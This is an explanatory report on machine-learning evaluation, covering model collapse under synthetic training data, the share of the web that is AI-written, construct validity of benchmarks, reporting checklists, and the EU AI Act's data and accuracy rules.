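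When new data replace old, each generation adds the full effect of its own noise to the errors from earlier generations. When data accumulate instead, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training set. Its noise moves the fitted line by 1/i as much, and since the error is squared, it adds only 1/i² as much error. The sum of the 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generations | New data replace old | Replaced by ever larger synthetic datasets | Data accumulate |
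|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. At generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, but the error is still less than two thirds higher than the first model's. Accumulating data also limits the loss of variance in the normal distribution example. If each generation adds n samples to the pool and the next fit uses the whole pool, the i-th fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(n i²). With n = 100, about 98% of the variance remains however many generations follow, compared with 37% after 100 generations when each generation's data replaces the last.

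Accumulation is the more realistic assumption, because nobody deletes the old web when a new model comes out, and developers already hold large collections of text from before ChatGPT. Even with accumulated data, errors grew slowly when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate pictures of faces, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. Developers may be unable to train on everything that accumulates. Schaeffer and colleagues say that when each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool, its test loss appears to level off, but nobody had proved that it must.

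### A small share of synthetic data

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a single generation of training in which a fixed share of the data is synthetic and the total amount grows without limit. They found that even 1% synthetic data can leave an error that more data will not remove.

This also follows from linear regression. Suppose that real data follow one straight-line rule and synthetic data follow a slightly different one. With unlimited data, a model fitted to a mixture ends up between the two. If the synthetic share is p, the model's rule lies a fraction p of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one, and its squared error is

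error floor = p² × (error of a model trained only on synthetic data)

With purely real data, the error would go to zero as the dataset grows. With 1% synthetic data, it stops falling at a floor of one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. With 10%, the floor is one hundredth of that error, and with 50% it is a quarter. According to the abstract of "Strong Model Collapse", with as little as 1% synthetic data, "larger and larger training sets do not enhance performance". That is true once the dataset is large enough for the floor to dominate. Suppose the synthetic-only error is 1 and the sampling error is 1,000/n, where n is the number of training examples. With 1% synthetic data, the sampling error exceeds the floor until n reaches 10 million, so more data would help considerably until then.

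Dohmatob and colleagues also call data "synthetic" if its distribution differs from that of the test data. This would include careless human labels and text from a different decade than the test data, so developers have always trained on some data that is synthetic in this sense.

The result in *Strong Model Collapse* is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions about the quality of synthetic data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulation model, the synthetic data are wrong only because earlier models had limited samples, so more data per generation makes the synthetic data more accurate. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the gap between the real and synthetic rules stays the same however much data there is. Real models probably have errors of both kinds. A later paper, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear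 Regression* (2026), took the error floor as its starting point and found that synthetic data can also help a model by reducing its bias.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation result, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as a rise in average error, which may be any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Others define it by changes in the shape of the distribution, such as vanishing variance, lost rare cases, merged categories, or output unlike anything in the real data. The last defines it as a change in how much additional data improves a model.

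Two groups can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In an experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar criticism of the preprint of the *Nature* study. The preprint defined collapse as losing rare cases and merging categories, but one of its theorems showed that the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. This happens because the fitted mean drifts, and it would happen even if no rare cases were lost.

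Their forecast depends on which definition is used. They expect models to lose some rare material, but say that nobody knows how much or how fast. They do not expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written depend on what researchers count. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. After correcting for the errors of two AI detectors, they estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

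In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They also used Common Crawl and one of the same detectors, but they did not correct for the detector's errors. Differences in what counted as AI text probably also explain some of the gap. But Visokay and colleagues found higher rates in English than in other languages, which should have made Pew's figure larger, so neither number is precise.

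Both studies cover old pages as well as new ones. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew's share was over a third. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that about half of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite is a marketing firm, but it used three detectors and found that each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. Even if the share of new articles stays steady, the AI-generated share of all pages can rise, because new pages are being added to a web that people mostly wrote.

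A developer's training data need not contain the same share of AI text as the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites and 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. A developer who favours well-connected sites will collect less of it. Filtering by hand can also work on a small scale. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes a collection of web text in South Slavic languages, for which the team manually checked the 250 most common sites in part of the crawl. The team removed 15% of the texts in a 2024 crawl as low-quality or automatically generated, compared with 1% in the previous version.

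### Whether newer models have suffered

The closest public evidence suggests that model-written text on the web has not yet badly damaged new models. Such damage should have stalled or reduced their ability to predict human-written material. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict a fixed set of held-out data after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from these figures that the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

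This is strong evidence against a general collapse at OpenAI, but weak evidence about rare material. The held-out data came from OpenAI's own code, and a model's average performance on code could improve while it got worse at predicting, say, a language with few speakers. Better training methods could also hide some harm from synthetic text. To isolate the effect of synthetic text, a developer would have to train identical models on older and newer crawls and compare them on human writing, including rare kinds.

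Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. To make the synthetic text, a model either rewrote web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from keywords or outlines. The researchers lightly filtered the output and measured how well the trained models predicted text from other sources, such as Wikipedia.

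With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rewritten web text and two thirds original web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. Textbooks that a model generated from keywords were clearly worse on their own. A mixture with two thirds textbooks was also worse than web text, but one with a third eventually did better. Rewriting probably works because each page keeps information from its human author, whereas a generated textbook can contain only what the model had already learned.

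The comparison somewhat favours synthetic data because Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, and some of the benefit may have come from tidying up poor pages. They also tested only one round of training on synthetic data, so their results don't show what happens over many generations. They describe their evidence on model collapse as mixed, because they found no sign of it with rewritten text but saw some of the predicted patterns with synthetic textbooks.

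### From a condition to a forecast

The *Nature* experiment supports the claim that models get worse if each generation learns indiscriminately from the previous one's output and little or none of the original data remains. Shumailov and colleagues used the word "indiscriminate" in their abstract, but they also called the defects irreversible and the process inevitable, and their title includes no condition beyond training on generated data.

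News reports often made stronger claims. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a 2023 *Scientific American* article, which said that even a little machine-written training text would eventually be "poisonous" to a model. In the *Nature* experiment, keeping 10% of the original data prevented most of the damage, even though most of the training text was still synthetic.

The conditional claim supports a forecast only if one also predicts that machine-written text will crowd out human writing and that developers will train on it without selection. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The measured AI-generated share of web pages in the summer of 2026 was between 10% and 24%. Even accurate figures could give opposite impressions. Graphite announced that AI was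 writing as many new articles as people, while Axios reported the same data under the title *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

People still forecast model collapse despite the evidence against it. In June 2026, Tom's Guide ran a story under a headline warning that AI slop "might be poisoning the next ChatGPT", although according to the story's own summary, collapse was not inevitable and tiny amounts of human data might prevent it (Caswell, 2026, *The internet is full of AI slop*). Schaeffer and colleagues argue that predictions of useless future models have drawn attention away from the gradual loss of rare material, which is more likely and tends to harm minority groups most.

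## How often authors state these assumptions, and what checklists and laws require

The *Nature* article on model collapse mentioned a condition in its abstract, but many machine learning papers do not mention the conditions on their results.

### What 195 papers reported

For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues sampled 200 papers from leading conferences, half on language (2017–2021) and half on computer vision (2019–2021). Five did not evaluate a model. For the other 195, the team recorded the metrics, the source of the test data and whether the authors reported any statistical uncertainty.

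| Number of papers with | Language (97) | General vision (73) | Medical imaging (25) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data from the training distribution | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Test data from another distribution | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| A calculation of statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

Some papers tested on both data from the training distribution and data from a different one. If every paper used at least one kind, 142 of the 195 (73%) used only the first, so their results don't show how the model would cope with a distribution shift. Authors often called a model "significantly better" without calculating statistical significance, and none of the general vision papers reported such a calculation. Error bars appeared in 40% of the medical imaging papers but only 9% of the others. Few authors broke their results down by group, and none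 analysed fairness.

These figures show how often authors relied on the data assumption, but not how often they left it unstated, because the coding had no category for stated assumptions. However, Hutchinson and colleagues add that the papers generally did not discuss uncertainty about distributions.

The usual practice can reasonably be defended when researchers want to know which learning algorithm is better. They can compare algorithms on data from one distribution, and the ImageNet rankings suggest that such comparisons often hold on other data. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish this purpose from evaluating a model for a particular application. A hospital choosing a model needs an evaluation for its own application, but will mostly find papers that compare algorithms.

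### From fitness for use to accuracy on a sample

Hutchinson and colleagues describe six assumptions that together reduce the question of whether a model is fit for a particular use to the model's accuracy on a sample. Each assumption replaces the quantity of interest with a simpler one. They use "ecosystem" for the people and systems around the model, X for the inputs, Y for the correct labels and Ŷ for the model's answers, and a prime marks test data. The table applies their steps to the foot ulcer model from the first section.

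| Assumption | What is left to measure | What drops out for the ulcer model | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism: only effects matter | Utility(model + ecosystem) | Whether patients agreed to the use of their records | None of the three |
| Abstractability from context: inputs, labels and answers describe the whole situation | Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) | Whether doctors act on alarms, and how this changes later records | Use |
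| Input myopia: inputs no longer matter once the model has answered | Utility(Ŷ, Y) | Whether most of the missed ulcers are in one group of patients | Metric |
| Quantifiability: all harms and benefits fit on one scale | E[Utility(ŷ, y)] | Whether an amputation and a wasted afternoon have a common measure | Metric |
| Equivalent failures: every error counts the same | P(ŷ = y) | The greater harm of a missed ulcer than of a false alarm | Metric |
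| Test data validity: the sample resembles the cases in use | P(ŷ′ = y′) | The lower rate of ulcers in general practice | Data |

The match is not exact. Abstractability also involves the metric assumption, because it means treating the recorded label as the truth, as the developers of the health-care algorithm did with spending. Test data validity can fail through leakage as well as distribution shift.

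Better evaluations usually drop one or two of the six assumptions and keep the rest. A team that tests its model on data from a new hospital drops only the assumption of test data validity. A fairness audit that compares sensitivity between groups drops input myopia and equivalent failures but still accepts the label, so it could have missed the problem with the health-care algorithm. Hutchinson and colleagues concede that nobody can always avoid every assumption. They ask evaluators to acknowledge the ones they keep and to add other evidence, such as comments from a few people whom the system would affect.

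### Whether language model benchmarks measure what they name

The metric assumption matters especially for language models, because many benchmarks are presented as measuring abstract abilities such as reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Keywords and a language model were used to narrow 46,114 papers to 522, and 29 experts made the final selection. For each paper, an expert answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the authors' claims.

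The experts reviewed 46 of the papers twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this would mean that the two answers matched about 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are approximate.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, counted generously to include authors' suggestions that their design captured users' aims better than earlier ones. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, the same as the share of papers reporting significance in the earlier survey. The two samples are too different to establish a trend, but there is no sign of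 much improvement.

The data assumption was often weakly supported too, since only 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to choose their questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. These questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how well it would handle larger numbers.

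Researchers can check a claim of validity by comparing benchmarks. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly and agree less with tests of other concepts. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test this. They left out four benchmarks on which the models scored too much alike and four whose results depended heavily on the format of the answers, then grouped the other 48 by the concept each was meant to measure.

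Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Among tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, many correlations between model rankings were close to zero or negative. Ability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because model rankings on knowledge tests matched those on reasoning tests about as closely as rankings on different reasoning tests matched each other.

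Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions, using a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the AI model and b is the difficulty of the question. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict held-out answers better. When a knowledge test was paired with a reasoning test, separate abilities raised the AUC of these predictions by only 0.011 on average, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The gain was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones, which shows that the method could detect a difference where one was expected.

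Knowledge and reasoning may be different abilities even if their scores correlate. In schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, and model size may similarly raise both knowledge and reasoning scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that size predicts benchmark scores so strongly that statistical estimates of separate abilities can end up measuring little else. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability. They also warn that tests of a broad concept such as bias may disagree because they validly measure different parts of it. Their results are better evidence about what a reader can infer from a table of scores than about whether the abilities are distinct. High scores on five ability benchmarks provide much less than five separate pieces of evidence, and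 a good score on one bias benchmark may not predict the score on another.

The way a benchmark is scored also affected the rankings. In a regression on score format and concept, sharing a format (coefficient 0.275) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.138).

BBQ, a test of social bias, had one of the clearest problems. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). AI companies often report this accuracy as their only result on bias, so a reader could mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

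### Worksheets, checklists and reporting standards

In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) developed a worksheet that helps authors find and explain the limitations of their research, and refined it with 30 researchers. Authors first list the constraints, setbacks and decisions behind a study, then work out how each limits their conclusions. An early version began with a list of common types of limitation, but participants tended to fixate on the examples.

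Conferences and journals have also introduced checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has had one since 2021. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a reporting standard for medical prediction models. REFORMS, also published in 2024, is for scientists in any field who use machine learning. Its 19 authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, who compiled the survey of leakage.

| | Data assumption | Metric assumption | Use assumption |
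|---|---|---|---|
| REAL ML | Choice of datasets, and technical assumptions such as independent draws | Choice of metrics | Mostly left to separate discussions of social impact |
| NeurIPS checklist | Strong assumptions and the scope of the claims | Only as part of general limitations | Possible harms to society |
| TRIPOD+AI | Sources of the data and how representative they are | Reasons for choosing the outcome to predict | Intended users and the model's place in patients' care |
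| REFORMS | The population a claim is about, and checks for leakage | Reasons for choosing the metrics | Little, since it is about scientific claims |

None of the four requires evidence about what happens once people act on a model's output. An author could complete the TRIPOD+AI checklist for a sepsis model without knowing whether its alerts lead to earlier treatment.

There is little evidence that these tools change papers. Participants in the REAL ML study reported feeling more prepared and more willing to discuss limitations, but this doesn't show that their later papers changed. They had also volunteered, and the four who tested the nearly final version were colleagues or close collaborators of the tool's makers. A year after NeurIPS introduced its checklist, Smith and colleagues still described discussion of limitations as uncommon in machine learning. The low rate of statistical testing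 in benchmark papers up to 2024 is also discouraging, although nobody knows what authors would have written without a checklist. In medicine, five years after the original TRIPOD standard was published in 2015, Roberts and colleagues still had to exclude hundreds of COVID-19 imaging papers, mostly for poor documentation.

Authors may leave out limitations partly because they fear that admitting them will make rejection more likely. More than half of the participants in the REAL ML study raised this fear. One said reviewers may reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another had left out limitations that could affect society because other papers did not discuss such limitations. Some junior researchers said their advisers had told them they were listing too many. NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Requiring all authors to answer the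 same questions should also help, because an admission then stands out less.

But compulsory questions make it easier to treat the answers as a formality. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that authors often use limitations sections to beg reviewers' forgiveness or to mention a weakness only to dismiss it. Someone reporting a pneumonia model could satisfy most checklists by writing that the data came from two hospitals. Readers would learn far more from separate scores for each hospital, which Zech and colleagues found to be well below the combined score. One participant objected that speculative warnings can cause needless worry and discourage useful research. This is a fair objection to listing everything that might go wrong, but it doesn't apply to reporting where a model was tested and how it performed there.

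Checklists also have less influence over the claims of social benefit that open many papers. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that researchers rarely have to defend such claims because the field accepts benchmark scores as sufficient evidence for them. Many people also hold whoever deploys a technology responsible for its effects. Kou, Calacci and Lin want researchers to state these claims openly and defend them, even in research that is far from any application.

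### Publishing the answers to each question

Another proposal relies less on authors being candid. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers who publish a benchmark score should also publish each question, the exact input to the model, the model's response and the mark that response received. Its authors built an archive called OpenEval to show that this is feasible. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

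Item-level data mainly help readers check the metric assumption, by letting them find questions whose answer key is wrong, or questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Desai and colleagues needed such data to analyze abilities, and had to use about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end AI chips to collect their results. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified would have been more useful to outsiders if it had included item-level data.

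The data assumption is harder to check with item-level data. Unusual patterns of correct answers may suggest contamination, but proving it requires information about the training data. Publishing the questions also makes later models more likely to be trained on them. The proposal treats this risk as manageable and smaller than the risk of relying on benchmarks that nobody can audit. Item-level data provide no evidence about the use assumption unless the items come from real use.

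### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on the developers of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems for hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products. Two of the Act's articles deal with all three assumptions.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. A developer who tested an ulcer model only at a specialist clinic would struggle to justify selling it to general practices. Developers' data practices must also cover "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data are supposed to measure. Under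 this rule, the makers of a tool like the health-care algorithm would have to address their assumption that spending is a measure of need. Developers must also examine their data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions to state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Developers of systems that continue to learn after release must reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

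These rules leave gaps. The article does not define "appropriate", and requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It also does not specify which population the stated accuracy must describe, so the ulcer model's makers could state its accuracy without revealing that most alarms in general practice would be wrong. The specific rule on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn, but a sepsis model that never changes can still alter the records a hospital uses to evaluate it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify further legal problems in the article's provisions on robustness, meaning resilience to disruptions in performance.

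The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, says that regulators should presume a system meets the relevant data requirement if its developers trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting it is intended for. Such data reduce the risk of distribution shift, but their labels can still be poor.

None of these requirements applies yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

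The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. These matter because regulators presume that a system built to an official standard complies with the corresponding rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how companies manage quality. Developers therefore still lack official standards for showing that their data are representative or that their systems' accuracy is appropriate.

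The amendments did not change Article 15 or the requirements of Article 10 described above. But they allow the Commission to limit how far both articles apply to AI in certain regulated products, if the laws on those products already give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which systems this will cover.

The Act regulates products rather than research papers, and the detailed documentation it requires is meant for regulators and official assessors. Readers of a paper may therefore never see the assumptions a developer has written down.

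Even published compliance data can mislead. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, discuss the crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. These reports help to spot dangerous incidents, but they do not include how far each company's cars drove. Suppose two companies each report ten crashes, one after a million miles in city traffic and the other after five million miles on motorways. The second company's crash rate is a fifth of the first's, but this may be because its cars drove on easier roads. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone comparing systems in use should first write an "evaluation contract" that states the ability in question, the outcome used to measure it, the amount and conditions of use, how the data were collected, and what the system is being compared with.
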